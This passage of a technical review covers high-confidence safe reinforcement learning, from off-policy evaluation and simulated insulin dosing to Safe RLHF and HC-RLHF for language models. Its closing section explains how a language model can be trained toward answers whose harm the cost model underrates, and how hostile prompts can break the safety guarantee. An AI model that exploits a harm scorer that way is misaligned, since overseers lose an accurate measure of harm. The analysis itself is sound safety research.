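$$\hat{J}_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w(H_k)\,C(H_k), \qquad w(H) = \prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where C(H) is the total cost of history H, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that π chooses the recorded action in the recorded situation. The probabilities of traffic, weather and other people's behaviour do not appear, because they are the same under both policies and cancel out. The company only has to know how likely each policy was to take each action. If it has to estimate the baseline's probabilities, errors in them can bias the result.

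*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to use records from other policies to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's return. A Seldonian algorithm can use the same approach for any score the user gives to histories.

The method requires overlap, which means that the baseline must sometimes take every action that the new policy might take. Suppose the courier has always used the slow route and the company considers always using the fast one. Every recorded trip then has a weight of 0, so the estimated collision rate is 0 and the untried policy looks perfectly safe, although its true rate is 0.02. Missing overlap also lowers the estimate of a return that cannot be negative, but that error is on the safe side because it makes the policy look worse than it is. Thomas and colleagues' reinforcement-learning algorithm requires overlap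 and rejects any candidate for which the records contain no usable history.

Long episodes cause a different problem, because the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and that the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is always 1, but its variance is 1.04ᵀ − 1 after T steps. That is about 0.5 after 10 steps, 50 after 100 and 2,550 after 200. A typical history of 200 steps contains each action about 100 times and has a weight of only 0.017. A few histories with enormous weights bring the average up to 1, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the records include them.

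Weights also increase the amount of data the safety test needs. A collision on a fast trip now counts as 2 and one on a slow trip as 0.89, so the exact binomial test no longer applies. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but doubling the range of possible values quadruples the number of trips it needs, to about 240,000 without a single collision. This is largely why reinforcement-learning versions often rely on approximate tests.

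### Testing a short list on the same data

The reinforcement-learning algorithm in the *Science* paper takes a short list of candidate policies from the user, perhaps a few ideas for improving the current policy, and tests them all on the same records without splitting the data. It divides δ equally among the bounds, so with l candidates each bound may fail with probability δ/(l + 1). The extra share is for the baseline, whose score the algorithm also has to estimate. The chance that any bound fails is then at most δ, so the algorithm can safely choose the candidate with the highest estimated return among those that pass. If none passes, it returns NSF.

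A candidate must be at least as safe as the baseline, so it passes only if the lower bound on its score is at least as high as the upper bound on the baseline's. A candidate exactly as safe as the baseline meets the requirement but will rarely pass, because both estimates are uncertain.

The algorithm also avoids multiplying ratios over a long episode. It draws a policy at random at the start of each episode (a simulated day in the insulin-dosing experiment) and follows it to the end, so each candidate is a probability distribution over policies. The weight is then a single ratio, the probability of drawing that policy under the candidate distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The drawback is that the algorithm needs records from many different policies that have already been tried.

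When δ is divided among the candidates, the number of trips each test needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the courier's 20 policies and an absolute limit, each test gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the exact test needs 1,196 clean trips, twice the 598 needed for a single policy. But the longer test makes an acceptable policy harder to certify. The slow route has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 1,196 trips without a collision.

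The choice between a short list and a split depends partly on whether the candidates can share data. If each of the 20 policies needs its own trips, the short list takes 23,920 trips in total, while a split that tries each policy 100 times and then tests one of them 598 times takes 2,598. The short list looks much better if importance sampling lets the same records serve for every candidate. A neural network has countless possible settings, so a short list is not an option unless another method first reduces them to a few.

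*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which deals with clinical decisions, does this by combining the two designs. It uses one part of the data to propose policies, freezes the list, and then tests every listed policy on unused data. The tests are exact binomial tests, and the allowed error covers each policy and patient group. The freeze is essential because adding candidates after seeing which tests failed would require a new argument that the results are valid.

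*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies the short list to robots that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. In a warehouse, for example, a company may control only one robot, while other companies' robots may slow down to avoid crashes or drive recklessly. The algorithm receives past records, a list of candidate policies and a list of policies that the teammates might be following. It uses one part of the records to infer which policy each teammate probably follows and how the warehouse responds to the robots' actions. It uses the rest to estimate the cost of each candidate, and divides δ equally among the candidates.

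The model of the warehouse reduces the variance of importance sampling. The algorithm first uses the model to predict a candidate policy's cost, then corrects the prediction with the weighted records. Researchers call this a doubly robust estimate. If the recorded action probabilities are right, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is poor, and a good model makes it more precise. In Zorzi and colleagues' tests, the algorithm consistently found reliable policies and needed less data than standard methods.

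The guarantee assumes that the teammates do not react to a change in the robot's policy and have not changed since the company collected the data. This assumption may well fail when the teammates are people, or robots that are also learning. For example, if a bolder robot makes others brake suddenly, data collected with a timid robot will not include that braking.

### Using the data more efficiently

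Both designs struggle when the effects of a policy are small compared with the noise in the data. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology company that wants to send text messages to the users most likely to respond, without a large rise in messaging costs. If the company splits its data, a policy that looks good in one part often fails in the other. If it divides δ among a long list of policies, it uses part of δ on many that it would never have chosen, which loosens the bounds on the rest.

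SNPL learns and tests on the whole data set by making the choice of policy less sensitive to the data. Picking the best record out of 20 is very sensitive, because one collision more or less can change the winner. SNPL adds random noise to the selection, an idea borrowed from research on privacy, so that no single person's data can affect the result much. This limits how far chance patterns in the data can influence the choice, so widening the confidence bounds moderately is enough to correct for using the same data twice.

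On data from a real text-message campaign, SNPL found policies that met the requirements up to four times as often as other methods, and those policies improved the main outcome up to two and a half times as much. One version of the method has a guarantee that holds for any sample size. The other performs better, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples, so it is quasi-Seldonian in the terminology used here. Both versions need a finite list of policies and known action probabilities. Both also apply only to single decisions, so they would have to be extended for a robot that makes hundreds of decisions per trip.

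Another way to get more from limited data is to change the policy only in some cases. After NSF, the entire baseline stays in place, even if the evidence for part of a change is strong. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy defer to a safe default or an expert in individual cases. Its algorithm uses half of the data to find the policy that seems best and others that are nearly as good. For each of the others, it considers a policy that abstains wherever that one disagrees with the apparent best. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among these abstaining policies.

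Suppose the courier can see the weather before it leaves. If all the policies that do nearly as well take the slow route in rain but differ on dry days, the learned policy can take the slow route in rain and abstain on dry days, leaving those to the baseline. During learning, abstaining brings slightly more reward than a random guess would, so the algorithm favours abstaining when the evidence is weak.

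Sawarni and colleagues show how to use this to improve on a baseline with high probability, but they measure improvement by a single outcome. A company with a separate collision limit would still have to test the resulting policy against that limit. Abstaining helps only if the default is acceptable.

### When the future differs from the data

The guarantees also depend on assumptions about where the data came from. UMass Amherst's toolkit page lists research on machine-checked proofs of Seldonian guarantees. Such proofs can rule out mathematical errors, but they cannot establish that a policy will be used in conditions like those in which the data were collected.

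Suppose the courier has a collision chance of 0.001 on dry trips and 0.01 on wet ones. In the town where the company collected its data, 10 per cent of trips are wet, so the average chance is 0.0019. In a town where half of all trips are wet, the average is 0.0055, which is over the limit, even though the policy and its behaviour in each kind of weather are unchanged.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) deals with this kind of change for programs that classify people. If the user knows the make-up of the new population, the algorithm reweights the test data to match it. In the courier's case, it would give each wet trip a weight of 5 and each dry trip a weight of about 0.56. If the user knows only a range for each group's share, the algorithm computes the upper bound for the worst combination within those ranges. A company that expected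 20 to 50 per cent of trips to be wet would have to plan for 50 per cent, and should usually get NSF.

In tests on US census records and the Brazilian student data from the earlier examples, existing methods, including ordinary Seldonian algorithms, sometimes became unfair when the population changed, while the new algorithm's classifiers did not. With enough data, its classifiers were also as accurate as the others. The guarantee fails if the true shares fall outside the stated ranges, or if behaviour within a group changes. For example, if drivers in the new town are worse at coping with rain, the old data on wet trips will be a poor guide, however heavily it is weighted.

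Other conditions change gradually, as when a robot's motor wears out or a user's interests shift. Chandak and colleagues handle this by forecasting a candidate policy's performance. Their algorithm uses importance sampling to estimate how well the candidate would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates and extends it into the future. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, it randomly reverses the signs of the errors around the curve and refits it many times. It also forecasts the existing safe policy's performance this way, and switches to the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound.

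They compared this with a similar algorithm that assumes nothing changes. The table shows results for the simulated recommender system. A violation means that the algorithm's policy did worse than the existing one, and the target violation rate was at most 5 per cent.

| Speed of change | Violations, assuming no change | Violations, forecasting | Improvement, assuming no change | Improvement, forecasting |
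|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The algorithm that ignored change was most dangerous when the change was slow. Fast change makes past estimates vary more, which widens the confidence bounds, so the algorithm keeps the safe policy more often. When change is slow, the bounds stay narrow but are centred on an out-of-date value. Forecasting kept violations near the target, though slightly above it at the two higher speeds of change, and it produced somewhat less improvement when nothing was changing.

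The forecast works only if performance changes smoothly and for reasons unrelated to the policy's own actions. A damaged sensor or a newly opened road can cause a sudden jump that a curve fitted to past data will not predict. The company would then have to return to a policy it trusts and collect new data.

### Dependent trips and repeated tests

The 598-trip calculation assumes that trips are independent. Suppose instead that collisions happen only on market days, that each day has a 10 per cent chance of being a market day, and that each trip on a market day has a 10 per cent chance of a collision. The average rate is then 0.01, twice the limit. If the company makes 60 trips a day for ten days, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them is a market day, and the policy then passes with 600 trips without a collision. If trips were independent and had the same average rate, the chance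 of 600 trips without a collision would be about 0.24 per cent.

The remedy is to treat each day as one observation and collect data on many more days. A company that splits its data should also keep all trips from the same day in the same part, or the test will partly repeat information already used in the search. Chandak and colleagues' method likewise assumes that random variation in one episode is independent of the past. As a future extension, they suggest time-series models that allow for this dependence.

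Testing again after a failure also loses the guarantee. Suppose the company makes 598 trips and has one collision. A test with 947 trips allows one collision, so the company makes 349 more trips and passes the policy if there are no more collisions. Each test on its own has an error rate of at most 5 per cent, but a policy just over the limit now has two chances to pass, and does so about 7.6 per cent of the time. Adjusting a policy and testing it again on the same trips is worse, because the company can keep adjusting until something passes.

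The company can avoid this by using new data for every test and dividing δ among all the tests it plans. With two planned tests at 0.025 each, the first would require 736 clean trips. Chandak and colleagues reused their test data because setting aside new data each time would be wasteful. They acknowledge that reuse introduces an error, but consider it small compared with the error of assuming that nothing changes. The violation rates in the table already include the effect of reuse.

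## The insulin-dosing experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the short-list algorithm on a computer-simulated patient, using the insulin-dosing problem from the earlier examples. In type 1 diabetes the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood. Too small a dose before a meal leaves blood sugar high, which harms health over the long term, and too large a dose makes it low, which can cause confusion, coma or death.

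### The dose calculator

Many people with diabetes use a bolus calculator, a program in a pump or phone that works out the mealtime dose. The experiment used a simple one:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

The first term corrects blood sugar that is already off target, and the second covers the meal. The correction factor (CF) is how far one unit of insulin should lower blood sugar, and the carbohydrate ratio (CR) is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit should cover. The target was 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

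Suppose a person's blood sugar is 158 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, it is about 12.1 units. The first pair of settings was close to the best available for the simulated patient, while the second caused frequent low blood sugar.

The right settings differ from person to person, and a doctor cannot work them out from age and weight. In the experiment, a hypothetical doctor proposed ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The baseline policy drew a random pair of values from these ranges each day, which produced records of how different settings performed. Each day was one episode, with three meals of random size at random times.

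The simulator, T1DMS, is a detailed model of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of diabetes treatments. Thomas and colleagues began with one of the simulator's ten adults, adult#003.

### Two scores for the same day

The simulator recorded blood sugar every minute. The return for a day was the average over its minutes of

$$r(g) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{(g-108)^2}{1623} & \text{if } g < 108 \\[2ex] -\dfrac{(g-108)^2}{3246} & \text{if } g \ge 108 \end{cases}$$

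where g is blood sugar in mg/dL. The auxiliary return, the separate score that measures harm, used the same formula below 108 and was zero above it. The requirement was that the expected auxiliary return must not fall below the baseline's, with δ = 0.05.

| Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Score per minute, return | Score per minute, auxiliary return |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| 70 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
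| 90 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 108 | 0 | 0 |
| 146 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 180 | −1.60 | 0 |

The return penalises low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar at the same distance from 108. But the usual medical limits are 70 and 180, and 180 is further from 108, so the return penalises a minute at 180 more than a minute at 70. A policy could therefore raise its return by replacing one minute at 180 with a minute and a half at 70. The auxiliary return rules out that exchange because it does not reward reducing high blood sugar.

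It still lets less time at one low value offset more time at another. For example, avoiding an hour at 90, a harmless level, would make up for more than six extra minutes at 54, a level doctors consider clinically significant. Thomas and colleagues therefore also checked how long their patient spent at or below 70.

### One patient, 200 trials

Two algorithms chose among the same 27 candidates. Each candidate was a smaller range of settings within the doctor's range, with a quarter of the area. Following a candidate meant drawing each day's pair of settings from its range. Both algorithms used importance sampling to estimate the candidates' scores from the baseline's records. Here, that mostly means averaging the results from the days when the baseline drew a pair from the candidate's range. A month of records contains about eight such days for each candidate.

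Scores varied so much from day to day that one can learn little from eight days of data. To reduce this noise, Thomas and colleagues adjusted the estimates using a model of a similar but not identical patient. The model was unsuitable for choosing doses, because the settings that worked best for it would have caused frequent low blood sugar in adult#003, but it could account for part of the daily variation.

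The ordinary algorithm chose the candidate with the highest estimated return. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm chose only among candidates that passed its safety test, and returned No Solution Found (NSF) if none did. Thomas and colleagues ran each algorithm 200 times, using between five days and a year of data.

| | Ordinary algorithm | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a new policy | Always | In some trials from about one month of data, in all from about five |
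| Increased low blood sugar | Often with little data, in roughly 5% of trials or fewer from about 75 days | Never |
| Lowered the return | Sometimes with little data | Never |

(The supplement equates five months with roughly 180 days, which is closer to six.)

The ordinary algorithm increased low blood sugar even though its reward penalised it, because with little data it misjudged the candidates.

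With less than a month of data, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was safe because it did not change the policy. The later results are more informative because by five months it was changing the policy every time, still without a violation. No failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, well below the permitted 5 per cent.

The guarantee caused little delay in this case. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about 75 days, roughly when the ordinary algorithm became reliable. However, a doctor using the ordinary algorithm could not have known when it had become reliable, because it returns a policy after five days and after a year alike.

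Under the baseline, the patient spent 1.02 per cent of the day, or about 15 minutes, at or below 70. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm's new policies always reduced this time. They also increased the time at or above 180, which the algorithm had not been set up to prevent, but by no more than a few per cent of its original value.

### Other requirements and other patients

Thomas and colleagues then changed the requirement and ran 32 trials of each version on the same patient.

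| What the new policy must not do | What the quasi-Seldonian algorithm did |
|---|---|
| Increase time at or below 70 | Returned policies, but needed more data than before |
| Increase time at or above 180 | Returned NSF in every trial |
| Lower the expected return | Returned policies, and kept failures within the 5% limit |

The first of these needed more data, probably because it uses less of the record. A day scores zero if blood sugar never falls to 70, however close it comes, whereas the original auxiliary return registers every minute below 108. A measure that matches the medical definition of harm more closely can therefore be harder to test.

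For the second requirement, NSF was the right answer because every candidate either broke the requirement or lowered the return. Thomas and colleagues could confirm this by simulating all 27 candidates. A doctor with a single real patient would have seen only NSF after a year of records, and would not have known whether another year of records would help.

That conflict came partly from the starting point. In the test mentioned earlier where the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar, the researchers had changed the doctor's range to 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF, which gives small doses for meals and large corrections. The algorithm never violated the original requirement on low blood sugar in that test.

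Finally, they repeated all four versions on the simulator's ten adults, using the original range for everyone, although it suited some of them badly. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5 per cent for every adult and every requirement, while the ordinary algorithm often broke the requirements. When the requirement concerned high blood sugar, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm typically returned NSF for eight of the ten, because no candidate could improve their return within the limit. A single set of 32 trials is weak evidence, since even no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 9 per cent, but the pattern was the same for all ten adults.

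These guarantees apply to each patient separately. Studies of dose calculators usually report an average across many people, but a calculator that helps most of them can still harm a few. Thomas and colleagues instead required that each person's policy not become worse for that person.

### What the experiment leaves untested

Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and warn against using the current algorithm to treat patients. They recommend further simulations that include physical activity, which can strongly affect blood sugar, and a more realistic delay between an injection and the pump's next measurement.

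The dose formula is also simpler than those in modern calculators. It ignores insulin on board, which is insulin still working from earlier injections, so two doses close together can add up to too much. The experiment also held the background dose between meals constant. *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning* (Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar, 2020) used a simulator from the same family and found that the best dosing rule differed considerably from the standard formula. Even with perfect values of CR and CF, the formula may therefore not give the best possible treatment.

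A list of 27 candidates can cover two settings, but not the thousands in a neural network. The test is also approximate, and its bell-curve assumption is doubtful with eight days per candidate, since so few days can easily miss a rare severe episode. Dividing δ among 28 bounds makes the test more cautious, because each bound may then fail with a probability of only about 0.0018. The absence of failures suggests that this caution was enough for these patients, but it does not validate the approximation for others.

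The ordinary algorithm was also a rather weak comparison, because it had no constraint and no option to keep the baseline. A method with a Lagrange multiplier, or one that kept the baseline unless the estimated improvement was large, would have been a stronger one.

Collecting the data carries a risk that δ does not cover. Importance sampling needs variation in the settings, but the baseline drew them from a range that included dangerous ones, and it had to do so for months before the algorithm could reliably improve on it. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues call the exploration needed to learn a patient's policy from scratch "often impractical". They study, also in simulation, a way to start from what is known about other patients' responses to insulin.

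### A repetition on another simulator

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a tutorial from the same research programme, repeats the experiment with the open-source simulator simglucose. It replaces the short list with a search over squares of settings, each a third the area of the doctor's range, and holds back half the data for the safety test.

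In 100 trials for each amount of data, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke the requirement. The unconstrained algorithm did so in some trials with up to 100 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm began to return policies with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days, nearly three years, to return one in every trial. "About five months" is therefore not a general estimate of how much data such an algorithm needs.

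The constraint did not reduce the return, which is unsurprising given how the tutorial scored blood sugar. The baseline's expected return was about −6.1 and its auxiliary return about −5.4. Low blood sugar therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the total penalty, so maximising the return already meant mostly reducing low blood sugar.

The repeated experiment was easier than real treatment in two respects. First, the researchers chose adult#008 because many of the other simulated patients reached impossible blood sugar levels within hours under any reasonable settings. Second, they set the limit of −5.4 by simulating 5,000 days under the baseline, more than 13 years of one person's life. A doctor would have to estimate the baseline's score from the same short record used for everything else.

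In an early version of the search, the researchers let the size of the range vary. The algorithm shrank the range until it contained only a few recorded days, and the average over so few days can easily be good by chance. The researchers fixed the size to prevent this.

### When the patient changes

Learning from each patient's own records is slow, so a developer may prefer to train a policy on one patient and use it for others. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how safe such policies are for new patients. They used eight constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, to train policies on a single simulated patient for each age group and type of treatment, then tested the policies on patients not used in training.

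The targets were more than 80 per cent of time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL) and a score below 5 on an index of clinical risk. On the training patients, seven of the eight methods met both targets on average, with 83 to 89 per cent of time in range. None met both on new patients, where the same seven achieved only 74 to 78 per cent. The eighth method stayed below 40 per cent in both groups. Training on one patient makes a large drop likely, and a more varied group might have reduced it. But a constraint that holds for one patient clearly may not hold for another.

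Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks each dose before the patient receives it. The shield predicts blood sugar over the next two hours for the doses the policy is most likely to choose, and makes the policy much less likely to choose those that seem likely to lead to unsafe levels. If blood sugar is already below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. The shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 points, to 93 per cent, for people with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, and by 8 points, to 86 per cent, for people with type 1. For people with type 2 who did not use a pump, the gain was 4 points, and their blood sugar fluctuated more than before.

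They prove that a dose the shield permits will keep blood sugar at or above 70 with a chosen probability, provided the predicted level rarely exceeds the actual level by more than a set margin. This guarantee covers one dose over a short period, whereas δ concerns the choice of a whole policy. The guarantee also has gaps, because the shield switches off its predictions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, where small errors caused repeated overcorrection, and because it makes a risky dose less likely without ruling it out.

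*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a similar check that reduces or rejects a dose when the forecast, including its uncertainty, indicates low blood sugar. In the same family of simulators that Thomas and colleagues used, a controller with this check had a risk of low blood sugar more than 60 per cent lower than other controllers. A Seldonian algorithm could choose the settings, with such a check guarding against a bad dose on a particular day.

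Patients also differ in what they want from treatment. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, let patients mark past records according to the outcomes they prefer. Their algorithm learns a reward from these marks but restricts its doses to a safe strategy, so preferences affect treatment only within those limits. They too tested it on simulated patients.

### Trials in hospitals and with patients

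*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports a policy trained on the hospital records of 5,228 patients rather than in a simulator. On 920 further patients, the policy's estimated reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians' own decisions. On 649 patients from an outside data set, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the policy's advantage shrank by more than two thirds. The policy's rewards are estimates of what would have happened if clinicians had followed it.

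A few systems have gone on to treat people. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a trial with 16 patients whose average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). The trial had no comparison group, so other care, rather than the algorithm, may explain some or all of the fall. None of the patients had severe low blood sugar, but 16 patients are too few to rule out rare harms.

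Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger randomised trial with 149 hospital patients over five days, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They call their system artificial intelligence but not reinforcement learning. Patients whose doses it recommended spent 76.4 per cent of the time with their blood sugar in the target range, compared with 73.6 per cent for patients whose doses senior doctors chose. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

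The main test in that trial resembles a Seldonian safety test. Ying and colleagues decided in advance that the system could be at most 6 percentage points worse than the doctors, and required the lower confidence bound on the difference to be above −6. The bound was −2.7. But it applies to an average over patients, so it doesn't show that the system was acceptable for any one of them. The trial also tested the system under supervision, since doctors reviewed every recommendation before the patient received the dose. They accepted 752 of 760.

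According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review of randomised trials, the term "AI-assisted" covers many different kinds of system. A good result for one of them is not evidence for reinforcement learning, let alone for a particular way of constraining it.

Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to start a more direct test of reinforcement learning in March 2025 (UVA, 2025). The trial adds a mealtime dosing feature trained by reinforcement learning to an existing automated insulin system. According to CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, participants use the system with and without the feature, in random order. The trial was still recruiting in May 2025.

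## Separate harm constraints in language models

In the insulin experiment, the simulator measured harm directly, as blood sugar. A language model's answers have no such direct measure, so developers can train a second model to score how harmful each answer is, and then require the scores to stay below a limit. Any guarantee about the scores applies to actual harm only to the extent that the second model estimates it accurately.

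### How one reward mixes helpfulness with harm

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The usual method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

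$$\Pr(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}))}}$$

where x is the prompt and r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that is one point ahead wins about 73 per cent of the time. Adding 10 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

The language model then becomes the policy. The prompt is its situation and the whole answer is a single action, so an episode has one step and the return is the reward. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because pushing the reward too high tends to produce worse answers that the reward model overrates.

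A person choosing the better of two answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. The person's choice records only which answer they preferred, so the reward model learns a trade-off between helpfulness and harm that nobody has stated. This trade-off plays the same role as the courier company's penalty weight, but it is set implicitly by thousands of separate judgements.

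### A reward model and a cost model

Dai and colleagues had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

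A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The safe or harmful labels set zero as the cost model's threshold, so that harmful answers should score above zero and safe answers below it.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

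$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where R is the reward model's score, C is the cost model's score, and raising d makes the limit stricter. This is a constrained decision problem with one-step episodes, and they solved it with a Lagrange multiplier.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small and now very dated model. According to their annotators, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the answers also became more helpful. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the constraint, because from the second round on, the researchers also looked for prompts that provoked harmful answers and added them to the training data. They tested the constraint better by comparing its adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and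 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 produced smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier.

The limit on average cost is looser than the courier's limit on collisions, because a safe answer has a negative cost and can offset a harmful one, whereas a collision count can't fall below zero. If 80 per cent of answers cost −2 and 20 per cent cost 8, the average is exactly zero, even though one answer in five is harmful.

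### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF also gives no assurance that the trained model meets the limit on prompts it has not seen. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, published in June 2025, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a Seldonian safety test. Their algorithm, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), follows the usual design: it trains a candidate on some of the prompts and tests it on the rest. The safety test applies the t-test to the cost model's scores for the candidate's answers. To make the candidate likely to pass, training maximises reward under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit:

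$$\bar{C} + K s \le \tau$$

where $\bar{C}$ and s are the average and standard deviation of the costs during training, and τ is the user's limit. K is a sum of two margins. One allows for noise in each training batch, and the researchers multiply it by 4. The other anticipates the margin in the final test, and they double it. With δ = 0.1, batches of 128 answers and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, so training aims for an average half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations. A model that meets the training constraint should therefore pass easily.

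The safety test is much more practical for a language model than for the courier, because a developer can run a new model on thousands of prompts without showing anyone the answers.

Chittepu and colleagues used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters but measured the failure rate only on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. In 30 trials, every candidate passed the safety test and also met the limit on a large separate set of prompts. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, just under the 10 per cent that δ allows. The test never had to reject an unacceptable model, so the trials are better evidence for the pessimistic training than for the test.

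In another experiment, LLaMA 3.2-3B was trained with Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF under five harm limits between 0 and −12. Both methods met the three loosest limits, but only HC-RLHF met the limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single training run, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a similar safety margin.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' answers to 100 prompts that neither model had seen.

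| Model and quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The advantage in harmlessness is less certain than the advantage in helpfulness. If the methods were equally harmless, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time for LLaMA and 10 per cent for Qwen. For helpfulness, the figure is 1 per cent or less for both. The advantage in helpfulness is odd, because a stricter cost limit should reduce helpfulness if it affects it at all. The judge compared one trained model per method, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of the result.

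Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer could go back to the base model if the algorithm returns NSF, but the base model may well be more harmful than the one the algorithm rejected. Their base model had learned to imitate answers from the same instruction data as Alpaca-7B, and Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to more than half of Dai and colleagues' test prompts.

### What the guarantee leaves out

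The guarantee covers the average score that one cost model gives to answers on one distribution of prompts. If the cost model does not detect a kind of harm, the safety test will not detect it either, however many prompts it uses. The test prompts are new, but the cost model that scores the answers also guided the training. Training can therefore lead the language model towards answers whose harm the cost model underestimates, and those answers will pass the test.

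Such errors are common enough to matter. Dai and colleagues' cost model agreed with the annotators' safe or harmful labels 95.6 per cent of the time in the first round, but about 85 per cent of the time in the next two, after researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harm.

The limit in HC-RLHF is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between answers, without labels marking each answer as safe or harmful. Comparisons indicate which answer is more harmful, but not where harm begins, so a cost of 0 need not be the border between safe and harmful answers. The test may therefore give strong evidence that the average cost is below zero without establishing what that means for a user.

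A developer could reduce both problems by having people label the answers to the test prompts. If none of 598 answers were harmful, the exact binomial test would support an upper limit of 0.5 per cent on the share of harmful answers, with δ = 0.05. People also make mistakes, as the annotators' disagreements suggest, but the language model would not have trained against their judgements of those answers.

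The guarantee also fails if the prompts change. Suppose answers to ordinary prompts have an average cost of −3, and answers to hostile prompts, written to defeat the model's training, have an average cost of 6. If 1 per cent of the test prompts are hostile, the overall average is −2.91, well below zero. The average rises above zero once hostile prompts make up more than a third of the total, and an attacker can send only hostile prompts.

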